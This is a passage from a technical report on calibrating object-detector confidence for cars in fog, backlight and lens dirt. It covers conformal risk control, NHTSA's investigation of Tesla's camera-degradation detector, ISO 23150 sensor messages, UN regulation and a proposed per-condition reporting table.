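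A simpler solution is to calibrate a threshold for each condition and always use the lowest. This needs no weather classifier, but it causes extra false alarms on clear days because the threshold is set for the worst condition.

### When one bin contains many kinds of fog

Even if the car recognises fog correctly, a single fog category can combine thin fog with fog dense enough to hide a car 30 m away. Suppose half the calibration images show thin fog and half show dense fog, and at the chosen threshold the model misses 8% of objects in the thin-fog images and 32% in the dense-fog images. The average miss rate is 20%, but the model would miss 32% of objects on a drive through dense fog.

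Smaller bins would reduce this problem. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that calibrating each group separately gives an exact guarantee for every group if the images within it are exchangeable. This requires more data. If n + 1 is less than 1/α, no threshold satisfies the formula and the method must keep every box. A budget of 20% needs at least 4 images per group, 5% needs 19 and 1% needs 99. At these minimum sizes, the detector must also find every object in the calibration images, so useful groups have to be much larger.

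Conditions can also overlap. Fog, night and a dirty lens make eight combinations, and some of them will be rare. Aldirawi and Guo show that the engineer can instead calibrate separately on all foggy images, all night images and all images with a dirty lens, then keep every box that passes in any group that applies. On a foggy night, this means using the lower of the two thresholds, which may keep unnecessary boxes. The guarantee still holds for each group as a whole, but not for foggy nights specifically.

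*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos et al., 2024) uses a neural network to adjust the threshold to the difficulty of each image instead of setting one for each fixed group. On polyp images, this raised precision from 39.5% to 45.7% while meeting a recall target of 90%. The method still assumes that calibration and test images are exchangeable, so its recall guarantee doesn't cover fog denser than any in the calibration set.

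Suitable images are scarce. BDD100K has relatively few images of fog, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). *FogDrive* (2026) offers 132,996 simulated frames, with three foggy versions of each colour image, which would allow a separate threshold for each fog level. But the frames come from only 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent examples is closer to 666.

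About 21% of the dataset's front-camera frames contain no vehicles. If an engineer calibrated on vehicles and counted these frames as having no misses, the detector could miss 25% of the vehicles in the other frames and still meet a 20% limit on the average miss rate across all frames.

### Calibration data for backlight and lens dirt

Taylor and colleagues have no separate bins for backlight or lens dirt. To add them, a carmaker would first need labels for objects that the camera can't see. An annotator working from a muddy image can't draw a box around a child hidden by the mud, so the child isn't counted in the miss fraction and the guarantee looks better than it is. Dense fog probably causes the same problem in any dataset labeled from the foggy images alone. A second camera with a clean lens, or a lidar, could supply the missing labels. For backlight, the second camera could view the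 scene from another direction or use a much shorter exposure.

The images would also have to come from the same type of camera as the car's, with its normal exposure control and behind the same kind of glass. Artificial bright spots like those in the VLM test would not be enough.

Backlight is easier to bin than fog in one respect, because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, without relying on the image. Clouds and buildings often block the sun, so the bins could combine the angle between the sun and the camera with the share of the frame that is saturated.

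Bins for dirt would need to reflect how opaque it is and which part of the road it hides, both of which a soiling detector could estimate. The main difficulty is getting enough independent examples. Because mud stays in place, 10,000 frames from one drive may show only one pattern of dirt. A carmaker that wants the equivalent of n = 100 needs about 100 patterns, each recorded on different roads.

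If opaque mud hides a quarter of the objects, the model misses at least 25% of all objects at every threshold, so the calculation correctly finds no threshold that keeps misses within 20%. In that case the method keeps every box by default, which would add false alarms without revealing any of the hidden objects.

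## Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera vision

When mud, fog or glare hides an object completely, a detector will miss it whatever threshold is applied to its scores. The car needs a separate function, degradation detection, which checks whether the camera image is good enough for the driving system and warns the driver if it isn't. Tesla's cars have had one since 2021. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, is investigating whether it fails in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

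The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla first offered as FSD Beta and now calls FSD (Supervised). The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (22 November 2024) classes it as Level 2 driver assistance.

### Judging the camera without a radar

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision, and it introduced the degradation detector as part of that change, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A software update added the detector to new and existing cars.

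Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily than light does and aren't disturbed by sun glare. If the radar detects a car ahead while the camera image shows an empty road, the mismatch is a sign that something is wrong with one of the sensors. A camera-only system has to judge image quality from the images alone, and a road washed out by glare can look much like an empty one. Many car radars, however, filter out stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

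During the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The document isn't public, and its title doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

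### The crash on Interstate 17

The only death in the case happened near Rimrock, Arizona. According to state police, as reported by KQED, two people in a Toyota 4Runner pulled over and got out to help direct traffic after a collision had blocked one lane of Interstate 17. A Tesla Model Y then struck the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

Police reported that the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, while NHTSA dates it 28 November. The difference may be due to time zones, since 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time. The sun sets there at about 5:15 p.m. in late November, so glare is a plausible factor, but NHTSA's public summaries don't link individual crashes to glare, fog or dust.

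A standing order requires carmakers to report such crashes to NHTSA. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. NHTSA gives no reason for the update, though the timing suggests a connection. Tesla later settled a lawsuit over the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, but the settlement doesn't establish that the detector failed.

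### What NHTSA alleges and what it has found so far

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The table compares the opening summaries of the two stages, taken from NHTSA's 2024 and 2026 documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

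| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Alleged failure | The system's controls don't react appropriately to reduced visibility | The degradation detector doesn't recognise the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The later estimate includes two more model years, so the larger number of vehicles does not show that the problem has spread. The change in the last row matters more because it shifts the focus from FSD's driving in poor visibility to the detector and its warnings.

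NHTSA has preliminarily found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It has the same concern about the updated detector, although it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect.

The summaries group missed detections and late alerts under "and/or" and do not count them separately, but the two problems need different fixes. If the detector's confidence that the image is degraded stays low in heavy glare, lowering the alert threshold would do little except add false alarms, and Tesla would have to retrain the detector or add a sensor. If the confidence rises early but stays just below the threshold, or if the software waits too long to confirm the degradation, changing the settings could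 give the driver more time.

Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. As in the fog tests, a missed vehicle has no confidence score, so the car can detect the danger only by assessing the whole image.

NHTSA's case covers only conditions that the car cannot clear. It generally excludes rain that the wipers can remove and darkness that the headlights can overcome. It also excludes most of the dirt that soiling detectors look for, if the car can wash it off, although NHTSA did ask about a December 2024 update to camera cleaning.

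NHTSA's count of nine crashes can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out every drive through fog or glare in which the detector worked. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that NHTSA asked in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents. In March 2026 the agency counted nine crashes and listed six recent incidents for further analysis, but it hasn't explained publicly how these relate to the 22.

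### Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes

Tesla examined the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the updated detector might have affected three of them if it had been installed in the cars. Electrek interprets this as an admission that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes.

The figure suggests that the update leaves a large gap. If the nine crashes were typical of the original detector's failures, the update would change the outcome in at most a third of such cases. "Affected" could mean that a crash was avoided or only that an alert came half a second earlier. But nine crashes is a small sample, and other drivers may have received a useful warning from the update and never crashed. Tesla hasn't published its analysis, so outsiders can't check how it reached the figure.

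### Photon counting against glare

Tesla's other technical answer to degraded camera vision is "direct photon-counting". The company said in an April 2025 earnings call that this eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that include it.

The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw light measurements rather than a processed picture. If so, it could help with the dark areas of a backlit scene. In the earlier example of a pedestrian against a bright sky, with the exposure set for the sky, the pedestrian and the road had values of 3 and 8 on a scale of 256 levels. A sensor with 4,096 levels would record them at about 41 and 123, giving the network much more detail to use.

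Raw measurements can't restore saturated pixels or remove the noise that stray light adds. In fog and dust, finer brightness levels help only until the remaining contrast is smaller than the noise. Photon counting could considerably reduce the harm from glare, but to say it "eliminates" that harm is too strong unless Tesla's sensor avoids saturation even when it faces the sun.

Changing the camera's output may also affect the degradation detector. If Tesla chose the alert threshold using processed pictures, that threshold may be wrong for raw measurements, much as a threshold chosen in clear weather was wrong in fog. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

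Tesla has also said that it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics.

### The driver's duty to supervise

Tesla told NHTSA in an April 2024 briefing that the car is not autonomous and that drivers must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view, a driver who meets fog or glare should take over whether or not an alert appears.

The agency objects that Tesla's advertising conflicts with these instructions. In an email that it later attached to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it listed Tesla posts that endorsed videos of drivers who were not paying attention. In its 2026 request, the agency quotes 15 more public statements and asks whether each is accurate. One is a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

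Even an attentive driver may not know when the camera has failed. Fog is obvious to the driver, but someone wearing sunglasses with the sun visor down may still see the road clearly while glare saturates the camera. If the car keeps driving smoothly, the driver will probably assume that it can still detect what is ahead. An alert is most useful in this situation, because the driver has no other sign of trouble and could easily take over.

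In its first request, in November 2024, NHTSA asked how each alert manages the "conveyed confidence" of the system. A car conveys confidence through how it drives as well as what its screen shows. NHTSA said the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

### What NHTSA asked about confidence and errors

The information request of 2 July 2026 has 24 numbered questions. Several treat the degradation detector as a classifier with a confidence score, a threshold and two kinds of error.

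| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| The confidence value that triggers each alert | How strong the evidence of degradation must be before the driver gets a warning |
| True and false positives and negatives for "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", with the threshold of each | The miss rate and false alarm rate of each version |
| The time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from detection to the alert | Where the delay arises |
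| The greatest distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range the cameras lose |
| The reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | Whether Tesla tested that drivers would still notice it |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false positives, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |

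NHTSA doesn't explain the two "Vision Failsafe" names. The Ranker seems to be the updated detector, because NHTSA asked whether each crashed car had it. For both versions, NHTSA also asked how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and requested ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. A detector whose data includes few examples of dust could do well on the test set overall and still fail in dust.

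NHTSA asked for measures of fog density, such as the visibility range, because the detection distances would mean little without them. A detection distance of 80 m would be poor when visibility is 500 m but good when visibility is 80 m.

The change of colour and sound concerns the driver's response, which the detector's error counts don't include. Even if the detector recognised every case of glare in time, a driver watching the road instead of the screen might miss a yellow message without a chime. NHTSA also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away or turn them off.

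### Why most of the alerts can be false

An invented example shows why a carmaker might want fewer alerts. Suppose that the camera image is degraded in one minute of every 1,000, and that the detector raises an alert in 95% of the degraded minutes and 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 minutes are degraded and 99,900 are not. The detector gives 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are true is

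95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a false alert about every other day and a true one about every two and a half weeks, so many drivers would learn to ignore the alerts.

Tesla could raise the threshold. The next table shows the results for the same 100,000 minutes if the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the share of degraded minutes detected fell to 80%, and if they fell further to 0.01% and 50%.

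| Alert threshold | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

At the high threshold, the daily driver would get a false alert only about twice a year, and most alerts would be worth attention. But the detector would miss ten times as many degraded minutes as at the low threshold. Few drivers would complain about these misses, because most misses would end without a crash or any sign that the camera had failed.

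The right threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about three false alarms for each extra degraded minute detected, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 60. That many may be acceptable if each one only shows an icon on the screen, but would be dangerous if each one slowed the car on a motorway. A car could use the low threshold for a silent icon and a higher one for a chime or a reduction in speed. The yellow alert without a chime might be part of such a scheme, but Tesla's reasons for it aren't public.

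Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right in 99.9% of the minutes, compared with 99.0% at the low threshold. All four counts are necessary, but even they can mislead if the share of degraded images is much higher in the test set than on the road, as with TiledSoilingNet. If half the test images were degraded, 99% of the alerts at the low threshold would be true instead of 9%.

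Carmakers also face pressure from regulators over false alarms. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed that investigation on 2 July 2026, the same day as its request about degraded vision, because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The braking complaints may not have involved the degradation detector. But when NHTSA asked Tesla about false positives, it mentioned unnecessary braking and slowing in reduced visibility, and asked whether Tesla used "threshold tuning" to reduce them. No public document shows whether Tesla raised the threshold.

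### How far the car travels during a warning

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is five seconds away from a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. If glare sets in at that point, and the software takes two seconds to detect it and another second to confirm that it isn't a passing reflection, the driver gets two seconds of warning, during which the car covers 60 m.

A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react uses up 45 of the 60 m. With firm braking at 7 m/s², the speed at the end of the last 15 m is

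√(30² − 2 × 7 × 15) ≈ 26 m/s

The car would hit the vehicle at about 95 km/h. To stop in time, the same driver would need 109 m (45 m to react and 64 m to brake), so the alert would have to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car reached the vehicle. Steering around it might take less distance if the next lane was free.

An alert immediately before a crash can count as a true positive and still be useless to the driver, so the counts that NHTSA requested have to be read alongside the time intervals. A fair test would count an alert as correct only if it left the driver enough time to react at that speed and in those conditions.

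If the detector must find degradation in every frame for a full second before the alert appears, brief reflections cause fewer false alarms, but the car travels another 30 m. A detector that is better at telling glare from harmless reflections could use a shorter delay without causing more false alarms.

### Which answers are public

NHTSA originally wanted all of Tesla's answers by 12 August 2026. On 5 August Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 questions, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moves the deadline to 23 September for the questions about the confidence threshold, changes to reduce false positives, photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of the crashes. Answers about the "Vision Failsafe" error counts, the time to an alert, the detection distances and the change from red to yellow were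 still due on 12 August.

The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published response, a recall or a closure. Tesla may well have answered on time without the answer being made public, since its earlier responses were largely confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) of 18 December, the company asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its first response "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and others could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole text of its summer 2025 response, so no public version exists.

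NHTSA told Tesla to supply a redacted public version of every file in its 2026 answers that it wants to keep confidential. The public versions could still omit the alert threshold and the error counts.

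## Reporting confidence condition by condition

After a series of crashes, NHTSA asked Tesla for detection distances in fog and glare, and for the error counts of its degradation detector. A carmaker could measure such figures before it sells the car and report them to the car's software, the authority that approves the car and the public. Existing formats and rules cover parts of this.

### What a camera can report inside the car

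A fusion unit is a computer that combines data from a car's cameras, radars and other sensors into one model of the surroundings. ISO 23150, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines what the messages between the sensors and this unit contain, so that carmakers can use sensors from different suppliers. In June 2026, eight new parts replaced the 2023 edition. Part 20, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), covers messages about the sensor's own state.

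Under "sensor performance", part 20 lists fog, rain, snow and airborne particles as impairments of the observed field, and dirt, dust, condensation and scratches as impairments within the sensor's own signal path. Backlight isn't among the examples, but both lists are open-ended. Defects and cleaning belong to "sensor health". Messages about "sensor calibration" concern the camera's position and alignment in the car, not calibrated confidence.

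ISO notes that the fusion unit may need these messages to interpret the detections correctly. Without them, the unit could interpret a lack of detections caused by a muddy lens as an empty road.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a draft of the first edition, names the individual signals. The uses below are inferred from those names, some of which may have changed since.

| Signal | Possible use |
|---|---|
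| Blockage status | Whether something blocks the view |
| Field of view reduction reason, with a probability | Fog 80%, dirt 20% |
| Horizontal and vertical angles | Which part of the view the message describes |
| Detection range | How far away the camera can detect a type of object |
| Minimum classification rate | The lowest share of objects that it classifies correctly |
| Maximum false positive rate | An upper limit on false alarms |
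| Existence probability | The confidence that a particular object is real |

With these signals, a camera could report that dirt blocks the left third of its view and that it can detect pedestrians up to 40 m away in the rest. The fusion unit could then treat the left third as unobserved.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023) added covariances to its uncertainty information, which describe how the errors in two quantities, such as distance and speed, vary together. Its vocabulary can mislead an engineer who comes from machine learning. In the standard, "precision" means how closely repeated measurements agree, whereas a detector's precision is the share of its boxes that are right. The standard's signal for that share appears to be "positive predictive value", which is also in the 2020 draft.

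The draft has no signal for ECE or AUROC. A camera couldn't calculate either on the road, because both require correct labels. Without them, the fusion unit can't determine whether an existence probability of 0.9 is as reliable in fog as in clear air. The supplier would have to measure this in advance and provide the results separately.

Part 20 also allows another computer in the car to send weather information to a sensor. A detector could use that information to select a threshold calibrated for fog, even if it can't recognise fog reliably from its own images.

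### What approval authorities and the public receive

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has the provisional number 185 and is much broader than UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It isn't in force yet. Participating countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

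The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said in March that it depends more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore include confidence and error rates for each condition in its safety case. Such evidence would also suit ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera can't see through fog.

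The flexibility makes comparison harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's first version lacks a common taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Two manufacturers could both exclude "dense fog", one meaning visibility below 50 m and the other below 200 m. The drafting group's session reports also don't mention a duty to compare confidence with errors at a stated severity.

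Later amendments could close both gaps. The drafting group expects at least two rounds, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Guidance could address the gaps sooner. The May 2026 draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, explains the requirements with examples but creates no new obligations, so it could recommend a common table, though not require one.

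Driver assistance falls under different UN rules. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, states that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions" and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. Tesla made much the same argument to NHTSA. But if the driver has to compensate for the system's limits, somebody has to identify those limits and explain them to the driver.

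The closest existing format for the public is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and asked developers to break down results by environment and instrument, among other factors. For a car, the environment would include fog and low sun, and the instrument would include the lens, the exposure control and the windscreen. Model cards are voluntary, and the format doesn't specify a unit for the severity of fog or glare.

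### Searching for the first failure

To say where a detector's limits are, an engineer has to find the severity at which it starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose to search for it image by image. Software adds a condition such as fog to a clear image x at a strength i, which rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. The detector fails when it reports a different class or when its box no longer overlaps enough with its box on the clear image. The first failure is the lowest such strength:

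F(x) = min {i : output at strength i differs from output at strength 0}

The detector's robustness is the mean of F over all images, and an image on which it never fails counts as 1.

Pettersen and Zhu tested four pretrained detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. They simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. The table gives the mean first failure, with the standard deviation between images in brackets. Detectron2 is a software library that offers several detectors.

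| Detector | Fog | Sun flare | Brightening | Darkening | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.844 (0.136) | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.719 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.435 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.430 |
| Detectron2 | 0.542 (0.251) | 0.545 (0.367) | 0.165 (0.278) | 0.885 (0.275) | 0.396 |

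Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the mean of 0.700 that relying on Faster R-CNN could be dangerous when the fog strength is above 70%. I would be wary of using a mean as a safety limit, because a detector can fail on about half of the images at fog strengths below the mean.

If the strengths at first failure were normally distributed, Faster R-CNN would have failed on 5% of the images by a strength of 0.700 − 1.645 × 0.184 ≈ 0.40, and YOLOv11s by about 0.16. Pettersen and Zhu suggest taking the standard deviation into account. With 100 images, an engineer could also sort these strengths and use the fifth lowest as the limit, without assuming any distribution.

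The definition of failure also has weaknesses. It compares the detector with its own output on the clear image, so a pedestrian missed in that image never counts as a failure. The experiment also used only the best-recognised object in each image, so if the detector's best box moved from one car to another, the test would presumably record a failure even if the detector still found both cars.

Average confidence fell gradually as the simulated fog thickened. Under flare, brightening and darkening, it hardly changed over most of the range. Yet the two YOLO models first failed, on average, at a brightening strength of about 0.25, so their output had changed on many images while average confidence was still steady. Some of these changes may only have been switches between two correctly detected objects.

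The simulation caused some of the results. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between strengths of 0 and 0.025, then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the software that draws the snow. A search that stops at the first failure is especially sensitive to such jumps, and it doesn't show whether the detector works again at a higher strength.

A second experiment used the method to test whether training on simulated bad weather helps detectors find cones on a racing track. One round of extra training raised the mean first failure from 0.839 to 0.896, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for sun flare. Further rounds brought no overall improvement, and in snow even the best retrained model did worse than the original (0.697 against 0.724).

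Pettersen and Zhu point out that a fog strength of 0.7 has no meaning on the road until someone converts it to a visibility range. Fauzan and Surya already simulated fog in metres of visibility, so the same search could use that unit.

### A specimen report

A useful report would put severity, errors and confidence side by side. The row below is for Qwen3-VL-2B identifying objects in simulated fog. A dash means nobody measured the value.

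| Condition and severity | Images | Real or synthetic | Miss rate at deployed threshold | False alarms at deployed threshold | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility 15.6 m, median scene depth 13.8 m | 1,000 | Synthetic fog on real photographs | – | – | 0.91 (internal) | at least 0.17 | 0.89 | 44% ("too unclear") |

The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.91 − 0.74 = 0.17.

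The miss rate is blank because the experiment had no deployed threshold. With no threshold applied, the model was wrong on 26% of the questions. False alarms are blank because every red box contained an object. Rows for backlight and dirt would be empty because Fauzan and Surya tested only fog and ocean water.

The row for YOLOv8n in the ACDC test would have different blanks. It would show 490 real images, miss rates for each class and an ECE of 0.0125, but no visibility range or score cut-off.

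Each column exposes an error that the others can hide.

| Column | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Condition and severity | "Heavy" fog that is too thin to make the model fail |
| Number of images | A good result that could be due to chance |
| Real or synthetic | A simulation that omits part of the condition, such as the camera's change of exposure in glare |
| Miss rate | Objects without a box, which ECE and AUROC ignore |
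| False alarms | A low miss rate achieved by keeping almost every box |
| Mean confidence | Confidence that stays high while accuracy falls |
| ECE | Overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out in the mean |
| AUROC | Confidence that can't separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Abstention rate | Low error rates that the model achieves by declining difficult questions |

The threshold has to be the one the car would use on the road. If the engineer chose the best threshold for each condition afterwards, the report would hide how a clear-weather threshold fails in fog. If the car changes its threshold with the weather, the test should include the frames in which the car misjudges the weather.

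### Too many combinations, too few images

Because conditions can occur together, the number of rows grows quickly. Five levels of fog, four of glare, four of dirt, and dry or wet roads make 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 160 combinations. At 100 images per combination, the test would need 16,000.

An engineer doesn't have to test every combination. Twenty well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of levels at least once, such as the thickest fog with the dirtiest lens. Contrast in fog depends only on z/V, so the engineer can reduce the number further by not testing every distance separately, apart from some checks on small objects. Physics can also show which combinations need extra attention. Dust on the glass scatters sunlight, so a dusty lens facing a low sun may be much worse than either problem alone. A test designed around pairs could still miss a harmful combination of three conditions.

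Rare conditions provide few test examples, so the measured miss rates are uncertain. If a detector misses 6 of 30 objects, its measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%. With 60 misses among 300 objects, the interval narrows to between 16% and 25%. Both calculations assume independent examples, but consecutive frames from one drive are not independent.

A wide interval is a reason to include the row, because omitting it would hide how little anyone knows about the condition. An approval authority could base its decision on the upper end of the interval, 37% in this example, which would give the carmaker a reason to collect more images. Synthetic images can help if they have their own row. A synthetic miss rate of 18% would be consistent with the results for the 30 real objects, while a rate of 5% would suggest the simulation is too easy.

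ECE needs particular caution in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 30 outputs a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average, by chance. Spreading the outputs over several bins usually increases this error.

### Units for glare and dirt

Fog can be reported as visibility in metres, but backlight and lens dirt have no agreed measure. One candidate is the share of contrast that remains on a black-and-white test card. The engineer would photograph the card with and without the condition and compare the relative contrast between black and white. In the earlier example of stray light, the relative contrast between the pedestrian and the road fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so 20% remained. The same measurement works for a film of dust on the lens, and for fog if the distance to the card is stated.

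Contrast alone doesn't measure saturation, blur or position, so a row for backlight should also include the sun's angle to the camera's axis and the share of the frame that is saturated. For dirt, the report could give the share of the area relevant to a particular function that is covered, using the weights described earlier for lane keeping. Fine stripes on the card would show blur from water drops.

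| Condition | Invented example of a severity entry |
|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility 60 m |
| Backlight | Sun 8° from the camera's axis, 20% of contrast left, 6% of the frame saturated |
| Dirt | 72% of the weighted lane area covered, no contrast left behind the dirt |

These units describe the image, and two images with equal contrast may not be equally hard for a detector. Stray light adds noise that a film of dust may not, so a detector could do worse in backlight than behind a dusty lens, even if the remaining contrast is the same. The miss rate in each row would show any difference.

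### Turning the figures into a speed or an alert

The table is for engineers and approval authorities, who can use it to decide what the car should do. A driver approaching a fog bank can't do much with a confidence of 0.91 or an ECE of 0.17.

Suppose the report shows that a detector's miss rate is acceptable for objects up to half the visibility range away. The car should then be able to stop within that distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the highest speed v satisfies

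0.5v + v²/14 = V/2

where V is the visibility range in metres and v is in metres per second.

| Visibility range | Usable detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 60 m | 92 km/h |
| 60 m | 30 m | 62 km/h |
| 30 m | 15 m | 41 km/h |

The speeds apply to stationary obstacles on a dry road. Fog often leaves the road wet, which would require lower speeds. The car would also need a reliable estimate of the visibility range.

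When slowing down isn't enough, the driver needs an instruction and a reason, such as "Sun is blinding the camera. Take over now." The reason matters most in glare, which the driver may not have noticed. The figures behind the alert are still useful to the engineer who sets its threshold.
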